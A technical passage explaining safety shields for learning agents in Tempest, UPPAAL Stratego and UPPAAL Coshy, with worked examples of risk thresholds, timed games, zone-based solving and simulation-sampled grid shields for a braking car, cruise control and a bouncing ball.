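In their post-shield, the entry for the same position is "0{e}:2{w}; 2{w}:2{w}". The action before each colon is the agent's choice, and the action after it is what the shield passes on. The robot therefore goes west whether the agent chooses east or west. The post-shield blocks east, which the pre-shield allows, so it requires a stricter threshold than 0.8. With lambda = 0.95, for instance, 0.9 would be too low.

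The table has no column for the number of steps left. In general, a strategy that maximises the probability of surviving exactly 14 steps has to count them, because a risk may be worth taking near the end, so PRISM-games gives such strategies memory. Tempest's shields have no memory and, at every step, look up the safety values for the next 14 steps. This suits an agent that runs indefinitely, but the shield ignores any harm that cannot occur within 14 steps.

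### Absolute and relative thresholds

Write v(s, a) for the safety value of action a in state s. With an absolute threshold γ (gamma), the shield blocks the action if

v(s, a) < γ.

With a relative threshold λ (lambda), it blocks the action if

v(s, a) < λ · (the highest safety value of any action in s).

The two rules agree wherever the agent has a perfectly safe action, because the highest value is then 1. They differ in states that are already dangerous. In the original car example, without the truck, braking has a safety value of 0.9 when the car is at distance 2 with speed 2. Keeping its speed or accelerating makes a crash certain, so both have a value of 0. An absolute threshold of 0.95 blocks all three actions. A relative threshold of 0.95 requires a value of only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it allows braking.

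| Car's state | Action | Safety value | γ = 0.95 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 5, speed 1 | accelerate | 0.99 | allowed | allowed |
| Distance 4, speed 1 | accelerate | 0.81 | blocked | blocked |
| Distance 2, speed 2 | brake | 0.9 | blocked | allowed |
| Distance 2, speed 2 | keep, accelerate | 0 | blocked | blocked |
| Distance 1, speed 2 | any | 0 | blocked | allowed |

A relative threshold of at most 1 always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest action always meets it. But it doesn't guarantee any fixed level of safety. If the safest action in a state has a safety value of 0.5, a shield with λ = 0.95 also allows an action with a value of 0.475. In the last row of the table, a crash is inevitable, so the shield allows every action.

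Tempest's relative rule compares safety values, while the shield by Jansen and colleagues described in the Storm section compares risks. The two rules can give very different results when risks are small. If the safest action has no risk, Jansen's rule blocks every action with any risk, but Tempest's rule with λ = 0.95 accepts risks of up to 0.05. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001, Tempest's rule accepts an action with a risk of 0.04, which is 40 times as high, because that action's safety value of 0.96 is more than 0.95 × 0.999.

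### When no action passes

Pranger and Könighofer add a rule, missing from the 2021 paper by Pranger and colleagues, for states in which an absolute threshold blocks every action. Their threshold δ applies to risk instead of safety, so δ = 0.05 corresponds to γ = 0.95. A pre-shield allows every action with a risk of at most δ. If no action meets this condition, they call the state "dangerous", and the shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. The car at distance 2 with speed 2 therefore has to brake.

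This fallback is stricter than a relative threshold. If a dangerous state has two actions with safety values of 0.9 and 0.88, the fallback allows only the one with 0.9, while λ = 0.95 allows both. Pranger and Könighofer also suggest that a post-shield could choose the safe action with the highest Q-value as its replacement, which disturbs the learned policy least. The Q-value is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will earn after taking an action.

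An agent can reach a dangerous state while always obeying its shield, which cannot happen in a safety game. At distance 5 and speed 1, a shield with δ = 0.05 lets the car accelerate because the risk is only 0.01. If the car then slips, it arrives at distance 2 with speed 2, where even braking has a risk of 0.1.

### Small risks add up

A threshold limits the risk of one decision, not of a whole training run. Suppose the agent accelerates at distance 5 once in each of 100 episodes and otherwise drives as safely as it can. Each episode ends in a crash with probability 0.01, so the probability of at least one crash is

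1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If an agent makes 100 decisions, each with a 0.001 risk of a safety violation, the probability of at least one violation would be about 0.10. A shield that applies a threshold of 0.01 to each decision permits all 100.

The threshold does give a limit for the whole run if the number of risky decisions is known. An action's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk available in that state. The probability that an agent crashes during an episode is at most the lowest achievable risk in the starting state plus the expected sum of the excess risks it takes. Under a threshold δ, each decision adds at most δ, and the fallback adds nothing because it allows only the safest actions. An agent that starts from a state with risk 0 and makes n risky decisions therefore crashes with a probability of at most n · δ. Adding the limits for all episodes gives a limit for the whole run.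 To guarantee a total of at most 5% over 100 risky decisions, the user would need a threshold of 0.0005, and training runs can contain many thousands of such decisions.

Pranger and Könighofer's experiments are consistent with this. They trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, using shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and averaged five runs for each. The shielded agents learned quickly but still had a few accidents. Unshielded agents also earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The paper's claim that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" is therefore true only of single decisions, and only in states where some action meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0, no risk accumulates, and the shield gives the same guarantee as one from a safety game, as long as the agent starts in a state with risk 0.

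### Optimal shields

Some requirements have no clear line between safe and unsafe. A traffic light that keeps ten cars waiting is worse than one that keeps five waiting, but neither breaks a rule. For such cases Tempest computes optimal shields, which minimise an average cost over the long run:

```
<Optimal> <<shield>> R{"r"}min=? [ S ]
```

R denotes an expected reward or cost, "r" is the name of the cost function defined in the model, and S denotes the long-run average. Optimal shields are always post-shields, because they have to weigh the cost of overruling the agent's choice against the benefit.

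*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a controller that sets all the traffic lights in a city to minimise waiting times, with a local shield at one junction. If traffic from one direction is unusually dense, the shield may do better by changing the controller's command. The simplest cost of interference is 1 for every change and 0 otherwise. A weight w between 0 and 1 combines this with the cost of poor performance:

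cost = w · (share of steps with a changed command) + (1 − w) · (average number of waiting cars).

Suppose an average of six cars wait without the shield, and the shield could reduce this to five by changing one command in ten. With w = 0.5, interfering lowers the cost from 3 to 2.55. With w = 0.95, it raises the cost from 0.3 to 0.345, so the shield does not interfere. The learned controller can be modelled as the opponent in the game. The guarantee on the average cost then holds whatever commands the controller gives, provided the traffic follows the probabilities in the model.

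An optimal shield is a poor substitute for a safety shield because it optimizes an average over unlimited time, and the penalty for a single accident does not change that average.

PRISM-games can also optimise long-run averages, but only in "controllable multi-chain" games, where one side can steer the game with certainty from any state into any region that it can never leave. Many models fail this condition. For example, a robot might go through a one-way door, after which chance decides whether it ends up in a hall with short routes or one with long routes. Neither player can guarantee either hall, so PRISM-games cannot optimise long-run averages for this model.

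PRISM-games has this restriction in the method it uses to balance several long-run averages at once and show the user the possible trade-offs. Tempest optimises a single average, and the user has to set the weights in advance. According to Pranger and colleagues, Tempest needs no assumption about the structure of the game, and in 2021 they knew of no other tool that could solve stochastic games with long-run averages without such an assumption.

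### The 2021 experiments

Pranger and colleagues tested Tempest on warehouse floors with n × 3 shelves, for n from 2 to 20. The games grew from 5,184 to 186,624 states. This is a 36-fold increase for ten times as many rows of shelves, because each state records the positions of two robots.

For these floors, they computed a controller for carrying packages from the entrances to the exits by the shortest routes, a safety shield against collisions with other robots, and an optimal shield for blocked corridors. The safety shield used a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of λ = 0.9. The optimal shield penalizes the robot for waiting and sends it on a detour once the penalty grows too large. Pre-shields and post-shields took the same time to compute, as expected, because both need the same safety values and differ only in what Tempest writes into the table.

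For comparison, Pranger and colleagues tried to compute the long-run controller with PRISM-games 3.0, but it stopped with an error. After they adapted the model, PRISM-games produced safe controllers comparable to the safety shield, but took longer than Tempest.

In the other experiment, they computed optimal shields for a traffic light, capping the number of cars per road at k to keep the game finite. Tempest was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier program written for this task. The earlier program used strategy iteration, which evaluates one complete strategy after another, while Tempest uses value iteration. This may explain part of the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the code quality. Tempest's own developers ran all of these tests, on two kinds of model.

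### An error bound for games

In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer gave Tempest sound algorithms for stochastic games, meaning ones with a guaranteed limit on the error. Before that, Tempest had them only for MDPs. When a shield for a game had no step limit, the risks Tempest computed could therefore be too low, with no sign of this in the output. Shields with a step limit, such as the 2021 warehouse safety shields with a 14-step horizon, are unaffected.

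Interval iteration, which computes lower and upper values, already solved the problem for MDPs, but the first such method for stochastic games in general appeared only in 2018, in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* by Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues. Until then, the only guarantee for value iteration on these games required a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game. Tempest's fix follows the 2022 journal version, by Eisentraut and colleagues.

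Cycles cause the difficulty. Suppose a robot stands at a crossing, and a forklift driver, the opponent, can wait or drive across. If he drives, three outcomes are equally likely: he hits the robot, he gets past and leaves for good, or his engine stalls and he can choose again. If he always drives, the collision probability x satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, so x is 1/2. Waiting forever causes no collision, so the driver's best strategy is to drive.

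The lower value approaches 1/2. The upper value starts at 1 in both states, the driver's turn and the robot's turn. Driving now gives at most 2/3, but waiting leads to the robot's turn, which still has the value 1. The robot's turn leads back to the driver's turn, which also has the value 1, so neither upper value ever decreases.

Kelmendi and colleagues break the cycle by a step they call deflating. If the game stays in the cycle forever, no collision happens, so the opponent has to leave it to do any harm. No state in the cycle can therefore be more dangerous than the opponent's best way out. The only way out here is to drive, so the algorithm lowers both upper values to 2/3. Repeating this in every round gives

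lower values: 1/3, 4/9, 13/27, …

upper values: 2/3, 5/9, 14/27, …

After three rounds the two values differ by 1/27, and the gap shrinks to a third in each further round.

In an MDP, a solver can merge all the states of such a cycle into one because they have the same value, but in a game their values can differ. Suppose the robot can choose which of two aisles the driver enters, and the driver can always come back instead of attacking. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 in the first aisle and 0.6 in the second. The robot always sends him to the first, so its own state and the first aisle have a danger of 0.2, while the second aisle has a danger of 0.6. All three states belong to the same cycle, so merging them would lose this difference.

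Which states belong together depends on which of the agent's moves are bad, and that depends on values the algorithm is still computing. In each round, the algorithm therefore uses the current lower values to estimate which of the agent's moves are inferior, ignores those moves, finds the cycles that remain, and deflates them. Even if the estimate is wrong, deflating never pushes an upper value below the true one.

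The extra running time depends on the number of cycles. Kelmendi and colleagues built their method into PRISM-games and compared it with ordinary value iteration. On a game with 62,245 states and one relevant cycle, both took 8 seconds. On a game with 34,954 states and 17,477 such cycles, the time rose from 6 seconds to 59, most of it spent on deflating. A variant that explores the game through simulated runs took 4 seconds on this second game, because it reached the required precision after visiting 570 states, but 17 seconds on the first.

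Tempest's new Python interface automatically uses sound methods for both MDPs and games, so the computed risks are accurate to the chosen precision if the model is correct. Computing these risks is harder for games, because MDPs can be solved in polynomial time but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for stochastic games. Tempest also has to store every state separately, which limits it to fairly small models of either kind.

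## UPPAAL Stratego: safe strategies from timed games

UPPAAL Stratego works with real-valued time, whereas Storm and Tempest, as described so far, count time in steps. In many control problems, the exact moment of an action matters. For example, a car that brakes 4.9 seconds after seeing an obstacle may stop in time, while one that brakes after 5.1 seconds may not. Shorter steps can capture this difference, but every halving of the step adds states. UPPAAL Stratego derives its shields from a safety game, so each action is either safe or unsafe, with no intermediate level of risk.

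### A braking car with clocks

A timed automaton is a graph with clocks. The nodes, called locations, are the modes the system can be in, and the clocks are real-valued variables that start at 0 and all advance at the same rate. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the system to take the edge, and taking the edge can reset clocks to 0. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is there, so the system has to leave before the invariant fails.

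A timed game divides its edges between two players. The controller takes the controllable edges, which UPPAAL draws as solid arrows, and the environment takes the uncontrollable edges, which it draws as dashed arrows. *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that decides when to start a task, while the environment decides when the task ends.

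In a timed version of the braking car, clock x measures the seconds since the obstacle came into view, and clock y the seconds since the car applied the brakes. The brakes take between 1 and 3 seconds to grip. If they grip by second 8, the car stops in time. If the car never brakes, it hits the obstacle at second 10.

| Edge | Taken by | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving → Braking | controller | none | y := 0 |
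| Braking → Stopped | environment | y ≥ 1 and x ≤ 8 | none |
| Braking → Crash | environment | y ≥ 1 and x > 8 | none |
| Driving → Crash | environment | x ≥ 10 | none |

The location Driving has the invariant x ≤ 10, and Braking has y ≤ 3. The environment can delay the grip by up to 3 seconds, so the car must press the brake by second 5. Waiting counts as an action in a timed game, so the most permissive safe strategy allows "wait" and "brake" before second 5 and only "brake" at second 5.

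### Solving the game, then learning

Stratego's full models also contain probabilities and costs. In the car's model, the brakes' delay could follow a uniform distribution between 1 and 3 seconds. Stratego uses a uniform distribution by default when a delay has an upper limit. A cost could be the time the car spends standing still. David and colleagues call such a model a stochastic priced timed game.

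To find a safe strategy, Stratego first removes the costs and probabilities from the model. The costs only record what happens, so removing them doesn't change what the system can do. Without probabilities, each random outcome in the model becomes a move that an opponent may choose. UPPAAL Tiga, an older game solver built into Stratego, then solves the resulting timed game and returns the most permissive safe strategy. In timed games, a most permissive strategy also exists when the requirement is to reach a goal within a time limit.

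Stratego then restores the probabilities and costs, and learns a low-cost strategy from simulated runs in which the controller takes only actions that the safe strategy allows. The learned strategy is therefore as safe as the one Tiga computed, even if the learning goes badly. David and colleagues promise only a "near-optimal" cost.

For the car, the user needs two queries:

```
strategy safe = control: A[] not Car.Crash

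strategy late = minE(lost) [<=20] : <> x>=20 under safe
```

In the first query, "strategy safe =" stores the result under the name "safe". The word "control:" makes Tiga construct a strategy. Without it, UPPAAL would check whether the requirement holds for every possible behaviour of the controller. "A[]" requires the condition after it to hold at every moment of every run. Here, the condition is that the car is not in the location Crash. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, such a query returns either a strategy or the answer that none exists.

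In the second query, the objective "minE(lost)" is to minimize the expected value of "lost", a clock that runs only while the car is in Stopped. "[<=20]" limits each simulated run to 20 seconds, and "<> x>=20" ends the run when x reaches 20. The words "under safe" restrict the learner to the actions in the stored strategy, so its best option is to brake at second 5. Without these two words, it would learn never to brake, because a crashed car spends no time in Stopped. The user can also make the learned strategy depend only on certain variables by listing them between the time limit and the colon, in the form "{i,j} -> {d,f}" shown in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries*.

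Users can also refer to a stored strategy in later queries. David and colleagues model several people who share a newspaper, each with a preferred order for its sections. They computed a strategy that gets one reader, Kim, to his plane within an hour, then checked it for another reader, Marius, and found that it does not guarantee he will make it too. In the 2015 version, exact checks of this kind work only for strategies from Tiga. For a learned strategy, Stratego estimates probabilities and average costs from simulations.

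### What the missing probabilities cost

Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, point out that safety in this sense depends only on which events have a probability above zero, not on how large the probability is. This is a limitation only for users who would accept a small risk. Users who accept no risk lose nothing, because in the paper's models a strategy that is safe with probability 1 is also safe against an opponent.

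Suppose the car's brakes almost always grip after 1 second and take 3 seconds only once in ten thousand stops. The safe strategy still requires braking by second 5. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.001 would let the car wait until second 7. If the brakes take 9 seconds once in a million stops, even a car that brakes immediately may fail to stop by second 8. Tiga reports that no safe strategy exists, so the user gets no shield.

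UPPAAL's examples page has a travel problem that puts numbers on this loss. A traveller packs for up to 2 minutes and then chooses between a bike, a car and a train. The bike takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car takes up to 20 minutes in easy traffic, but with probability 1/11 the traffic is heavy and the trip can last up to 140 minutes. The train takes up to 35 minutes after a wait of up to 6, and is cancelled with probability 1/11, in which case the traveller can wait for another or go home and choose again. The requirement is to arrive within 60 minutes:

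```
strategy GoSafe = control: A<> Kim.Sydney && time<=60
```

"A<>" means that every run must eventually reach the goal. With the time limit, this amounts to a safety requirement that the traveller is never still on the road after minute 60.

| Strategy | Mean trip in minutes | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 | probability about 0.97 |
| Safe, with random choices among the safe actions | 33 | certain |
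| Learned for speed alone | 15.4 | probability about 0.94 |
| Learned for speed within the safe strategy | 22.4 | certain |

Under the fastest strategy, the traveller takes the car. The safe strategy rules out the car because heavy traffic is possible, and it allows the train only while there is still time to go home and cycle. Guaranteeing arrival on time adds 7 minutes to the average trip. A shield that allowed a 10% risk of arriving late would have permitted the car.

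If the deadline were 40 minutes, no strategy would be safe, because the bike is too slow, the car may get stuck and the train may be cancelled. The car would still arrive in time with a probability of at least 10/11. If the user deleted heavy traffic from the model, Tiga would return a strategy, but its guarantee would not cover days with heavy traffic.

### How Tiga explores the game

The fixed-point computation for finite safety games removes states one at a time. This is impossible in a timed game because a clock can have infinitely many values. Tiga therefore handles clock values in sets called zones. A zone consists of all clock values that satisfy a list of bounds, each limiting a single clock or the difference between two clocks by a whole number. For example, "y ≤ 3 and x − y ≤ 5" describes a zone.

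Earlier algorithms for timed games mostly worked backwards from the goal and could spend time on states the system never reaches. *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues, 2005) presented a method that explores forwards from the initial state. When it finds states from which one player can win, it passes this information back along the edges it has already explored. The algorithm is called on-the-fly because it builds the game while solving it and can stop before exploring every state.

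The method is described for games in which the controller has to reach a goal. To solve a safety game, one swaps the players and finds the states from which the environment can force the system into an unsafe state. The controller can stay safe from every other state.

In the car's game, the algorithm starts in Driving with both clocks at 0. The clocks advance together, so the first zone is x = y with x at most 10. The car can press the brake at any moment, which resets y. After that, time passes in Braking, and the possible clock values form the zone

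0 ≤ x − y ≤ 10 and y ≤ 3.

The difference x − y is the second at which the car braked. From some points in this zone, the environment can move to Crash.

A solver that treated the whole zone as one state would class Braking as lost, although the zone also includes cars that braked at second 2 and are safe. Since waiting in Driving also ends in a crash, the solver would wrongly report that the car cannot be saved. Cassez and colleagues show the same error in another example. Their algorithm avoids it by recording which part of each zone is known to be winning for the player trying to reach the goal. With the players swapped, this is the part where the car is known to lose.

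To find the lost part of Braking, the algorithm takes the clock values at which the environment can cause a crash, y between 1 and 3 and x above 8, and goes back in time from them. Both clocks decrease by the same amount, so x − y stays the same. The result is

x − y > 5 and y ≤ 3,

which contains exactly the cars that braked after second 5. The algorithm then returns to Driving. After second 5, pressing the brake leads into the lost part of Braking, and waiting leads to the obstacle, so all values of x above 5 are lost there as well. The starting point, x = 0, is not among them, so the car can stay safe.

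In a larger game, the lost part of a zone can grow several times. Each time, the algorithm rechecks the edges that lead into this zone. The process ends because there are only finitely many zones to consider. Once a clock exceeds the largest number the model compares it with, its exact value no longer matters, so the algorithm can treat all larger values alike.

Cassez and colleagues tested the method on a factory cell in which a two-armed robot carries metal plates to and from a press. The controller decides the robot's moves, but not how long a rotation takes or when plates arrive. They varied the number of plates from 2 to 7, which gave models with 4 to 10 clocks. When the controller could win, the version with all optimisations took 2 seconds for 5 plates, 12 seconds for 6 and 124 seconds for 7. When the controller could not win, the same version took 4,075 seconds for 7 plates. The simplest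 version ran out of its 3 gigabytes of memory at 5 plates when the controller could win, and at 4 when it could not.

In these games the controller had to reach a goal, so the algorithm could stop as soon as it found a winning strategy. A safety game swaps the players' roles, so the algorithm can stop early when the environment wins, which means no shield exists. It must explore every reachable state before it can return a shield, especially the most permissive one.

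The number of zones and locations can grow exponentially with the number of components. Gu and colleagues faced this problem with fleets of autonomous vehicles, where planning becomes exponentially harder as vehicles are added. They therefore reversed Stratego's order, using reinforcement learning to find a plan and then a model checker to verify it. The verified plan is safe, but it cannot shield another learner because it does not show which other actions would have been safe.

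### Why all clocks need the same rate

The step back in time from the crash worked because x − y does not change while time passes. If every clock advances at the same rate, letting time pass turns a zone into another zone. This removes only the upper bounds on single clocks, which the invariant then limits again, and leaves the bounds on differences unchanged.

If clocks x and y started at 0 and y ran twice as fast as x, their values would lie on the line y = 2x, which no list of bounds on x, y and x − y can describe. A quantity that follows a differential equation is even harder for a zone to represent. For example, the distance a braking car has covered follows a curve against time, and a zone can at best enclose that curve because its edges are straight and run in fixed directions.

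Even clocks that can only be stopped and restarted make verification undecidable, so it may never end for some models, according to *Stopwatches in UPPAAL*, a course page from the Technical University of Denmark. UPPAAL sometimes replaces the set of reachable values with a larger one that is easier to compute, but it may then fail to prove a requirement that holds.

Simulation avoids these problems because a simulator follows one run at a time and needs only the current value of each variable. According to UPPAAL's manual, clocks in simulation-based queries can therefore have arbitrary rates of change. Stratego's "hybrid clocks" follow differential equations during simulation and learning, but Tiga ignores them. In the car's model, "lost" has to be a hybrid clock because it stops and starts. Ignoring it is harmless because it only measures a cost. If the safety requirement concerns a continuous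 quantity such as a distance, the user has to give Tiga another description of that quantity.

### Cruise control, made discrete by hand

In an adaptive cruise control example from Stratego's developers, a car called Ego follows a car called Front and measures the distance with a sensor. Ego must keep the distance above 5 whatever Front does, and should otherwise stay as close as possible.

Speeds and distance change continuously, so the developers wrote a discrete version of the motion by hand. Each car chooses once per second whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Ego chooses first, and Front can then pick the worst response to Ego's choice. At the end of the second, a short function updates whole-number variables for the two speeds and the distance:

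```
oldVel = velocityFront - velocityEgo;
velocityEgo   = velocityEgo   + accelerationEgo;
velocityFront = velocityFront + accelerationFront;
newVel = velocityFront - velocityEgo;
distance += (oldVel + newVel)/2;
```

The last line adds the average of the old and new relative speeds to the distance. The result is the exact distance at the end of each second because the accelerations are constant during that second, so the relative speed changes at a constant rate. The sum of the two speeds must also be even, since integer division would otherwise drop a half. When Front is beyond the sensor's range, the function replaces the distance with a single value just above the maximum, which keeps the number of distances finite.

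The model also includes the continuous motion, using hybrid clocks for speeds and distance. In one 20-second run simulated by the developers, the discrete and continuous values agreed at every full second. A single run is weak evidence that they always agree at these points, but the algebra also supports this conclusion.

A scheduler in the model decides whose turn it is. In the forum post *Uncontrollable edges in Uppaal Stratego*, Soltani (2023) asked why the scheduler's edges are uncontrollable. Marius Mikučionis, one of the tool's developers, replied that these steps happen periodically, so the controller has no real choice about them and the learner need not record them as options. For safety, the model also has to include the intervals if an agent decides at fixed times. In the timed car's game, the controller may wait at second 4, but an agent that decides only every 2 seconds could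 not brake until second 6, which is too late.

When Ego drove at random, simulations put the probability of coming too close within 100 seconds at 85 to 86%. The developers then used the same pair of queries as for the timed car:

```
strategy safe = control: A[] distance > 5

strategy safeFast = minE(D) [<=100] : <> time >= 100 under safe
```

Tiga found a safe strategy, and ten simulated runs under it showed no violations. The developers also found the smallest distance the strategy permits at each relative speed. This distance grows with the square of the speed at which the cars approach, as braking distance does.

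The safe strategy alone was of little use for driving, since Ego could satisfy it by not driving at all or by going backwards. The second query minimises D, the distance added up over time, which makes Ego follow closely. Learning reduced the average distance after 100 seconds from 138 to 24. The relative speed stayed between −4 and 4, compared with −22 to 30 under the safe strategy alone.

In the discrete model, Tiga checks the distance only at full seconds, so the guarantee does not cover the time in between. If the relative speed rises from −2 to 2 within a second, the cars end as far apart as they started, but halfway through they are half a unit closer. Ashok and colleagues extended the guarantee to the time between checks for the same cruise-control problem. They used a guaranteed version of Euler's method, a standard way to solve differential equations in small steps, to compute sets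 that are certain to contain every position the cars pass through between two decisions. Their learned strategy was a list of almost 6 million configurations. Zones do little to shorten such a list, because distance and speeds are whole numbers here and Tiga has to treat each combination separately.

The cruise-control update was easy to derive because each acceleration is constant for a full second. A different system needs a new derivation, and Tiga never uses the differential equations, so it cannot detect a mistake in that derivation. There is no comparable one-line formula for a ball that bounces at unpredictable moments and loses a random part of its speed each time. A program cannot compute the exact discrete model in general either. Brorholt and colleagues explain that deciding which grid cells a hybrid system can reach from a given cell is undecidable, so they estimate the answer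 by sampling.

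## UPPAAL Coshy: shields for hybrid systems from simulation

UPPAAL Coshy uses simulation to find how a hybrid system can move between grid cells, then solves a safety game on the result. It needs no hand-made discrete model like the one for cruise control. It accepts almost anything UPPAAL can simulate, including nonlinear differential equations, random events and calls to C code. However, its shields lack the proof of safety that comes with a strategy from Tiga. The first release, on 4 July 2025, was a prototype built on a beta version of UPPAAL 5.1, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* lists it as a separate download for Linux and Windows.

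### The bouncing ball

The standard example is the ball that a player has to keep bouncing. In the air, its height p and its velocity v (positive upwards) follow the equations

p′ = v and v′ = −9.81.

When the ball hits the ground, it reverses direction and keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds the player may try to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. A hit speeds up a slowly falling ball to 4 m/s. It sends a rising ball downwards at 4 m/s plus 90% to 100% of its upward speed. If the ball bounces too weakly, the model enters a location called Stop, which the shield must prevent.

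The player can lose the ball long before it stops. The height of a bounce grows with the square of the speed, so after the worst possible bounce the ball rises to only 0.85², or about 72%, of its previous height. A ball that falls from 5.5 metres may rise to 3.97 metres, which is too low for the player to ever hit it again.

Tiga's zones cannot describe this motion, because their edges are straight and the ball's height follows a parabola. Coshy's method began in the thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022). Brorholt first tried to derive a formula for the cells the ball can reach from a given cell. This worked for free flight but not for bounces, where the algebra program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long. Brorholt and colleagues note that an exact answer for the ball exists in principle but may take doubly exponential time to compute. They settled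 for simulating many individual points and call this the "barbaric method", a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

### From simulations to a game

To solve the safety game, Coshy needs to know which cells each action can lead to. In the exact game, an action leads from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one point of C to at least one point of C′. Coshy estimates these transitions as follows:

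1. It spreads n points evenly along each dimension of a cell, from the lower edge to just below the upper one. With k continuous variables, this gives nᵏ points per cell.
2. It marks the cell as unsafe if any of these points breaks the requirement.
3. For each action and each point, it takes the action and runs UPPAAL's simulator until the controller has its next choice. It records the cell in which the run ends. It does this m times per point, because random events can lead to different cells.
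4. It solves the safety game on the recorded transitions with the usual fixed-point computation and stores the allowed actions for each cell.

For example, one cell covers velocities from 0 to 0.02 and heights from 5.00 to 5.02. If the player does nothing for 0.1 seconds, a ball that starts in this cell ends up with a velocity between −0.981 and −0.961 and a height between 4.951 and 4.973. This region overlaps four cells of the same size. With n = 3, Coshy simulates nine points from the starting cell, and the results fall in all four.

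The second step is exact in the common case where the requirement is to avoid a location such as Stop, because each cell belongs to a single location and one point is enough to classify it.

Each simulation runs until the next choice, so the time between choices can vary. *Uppaal Coshy* demonstrates this with a player who acts after a random delay of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. The resulting shield differs slightly from the original. Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 prototype required a fixed interval.

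### The query

A single query produces the ball's shield:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
    { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
```

The word "acontrol" stands for approximate control and replaces Tiga's "control". Coshy accepts only "A[]" requirements, and the one here is that the ball is never in Stop.

The braces define the grid. Coshy divides velocities from −13 to 13 into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 into 550, so both kinds of interval are 0.02 wide. "Ball.location" has two possible values, in the air and stopped, and needs no further details. The grid has

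1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells.

The ball is in Stop in half of these cells, so Coshy immediately marks them as unsafe. Each of the other 715,000 cells needs nine simulations for each of two actions when n = 3 and m = 1, or almost 13 million simulations in total.

The user can then write "under shield" in a learning query, as with a strategy from Tiga. They can also compress the shield first with a separate program called CAAP.

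### Variables outside the grid

Each variable in the grid multiplies the number of cells, so users may want to leave some out. A simulation still needs a value for every variable, so Coshy sets each omitted one to its value in the model's initial state. This is harmless if the variable has that value at every decision or does not affect safety. In the ball's model, the clock that times the player's decisions is always 0 when the player chooses, and the hit counter only measures cost.

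Omitting the wrong variable can make the shield unsound. Suppose the user of a cruise-control model leaves out the speed of the car in front, which is initially 20. Coshy would then start every simulation with the front car moving at 20, so the shield would let the agent drive up close behind a stopped car. Nothing in the simulations would reveal the mistake. UPPAAL's documentation warns that leaving out state variables may produce an invalid strategy, but the user has to decide which ones matter.

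The limits of the grid can cause a similar problem. A hard hit can make the ball faster than 13 m/s, where the grid has no cells. Coshy sends all such outcomes to a single extra cell that the system can never leave, and the user chooses how to treat it:

- By default, Coshy reports an error when a simulation leaves the grid.
- The user can declare the outside safe.
- The user can declare it unsafe.
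- Coshy can decide by testing sample states outside the grid, and treats the outside as unsafe if any of them breaks the requirement.

For the ball, declaring everything outside the grid safe is reasonable. A ball that hits the ground at more than 13 m/s rebounds at over 11 m/s even in the worst case, so it rises above 6 metres, where the player can hit it again. The automatic option is stricter. One of its sample states is a ball in Stop at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 m/s. This state could never occur, but it breaks the requirement, so Coshy classes everything outside the grid as unsafe, and the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

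If the grid for a water tank ended exactly at the tank's capacity, declaring the outside safe would be a serious mistake, because every overflow would leave the grid and Coshy would count it as safe. In the tank example from UPPAAL's documentation, the water level must stay between 0 and 10, but the grid runs from −1 to 11, so a small overflow still lands in a cell where Coshy can test the requirement. With 24 level intervals and five locations, this grid has 120 cells.

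### Coarse cells make a shield too strict

Even when every transition is known exactly, a grid can make a safe system look unsafe. In the random walk, another of the Aalborg group's examples, a player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1 by choosing between slow and fast moves. In Brorholt's version, a fast move covers a distance of 0.13 to 0.21 and takes 0.01 to 0.09 time units. Eight fast moves always suffice, since they cover at least 1.04 in at most 0.72 time units.

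On a grid with cells 0.1 wide, the player loses. In the worst case, the first move takes the player from distance 0 to 0.13. The game records only the cell, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the environment may continue from 0.1, which discards the extra 0.03. Rounding can also make each move use a whole cell of time. After ten moves, both distance and time have reached 1, and the player is too late.

With cells 0.02 wide, a fast move advances at least six cells (0.12) and takes at most five cells of time (0.10), so nine moves now cover at least 1.08 in at most 0.90 time units. This matches Brorholt's results, in which grids with cell widths of 0.1 and 0.05 allowed no action at the start, while a width of 0.02 allowed at least one.

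The exact game is a conservative abstraction, so any safe strategy for the cells is also safe for the system itself, as Brorholt and colleagues prove.

### Sampling can miss dangerous transitions

The proof does not apply to a shield made from samples. Coshy records only the transitions that occur in its simulations, so its game may lack some of the real system's transitions. An action can then appear safe although it leads to an unsafe cell. If Coshy wrongly keeps a cell in the winning region for this reason, it may also wrongly keep other cells whose safety depends on that one.

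Coshy can miss a transition because of where its sample points lie. If the dangerous starting points form a narrow strip between two sample points, repeating the simulations will never find them. The user has to raise n or make the cells smaller.

Random events are the other cause. The worst tenth of the ball's bounces, in which it keeps between 85% and 86.2% of its speed, has a probability of 0.1. Suppose that from every point in some cell only these bounces lead to an unsafe cell. With n = 3 there are nine sample points, and the probability that none of the simulations shows the danger is

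0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for m = 1

0.9¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.000000006 for m = 20.

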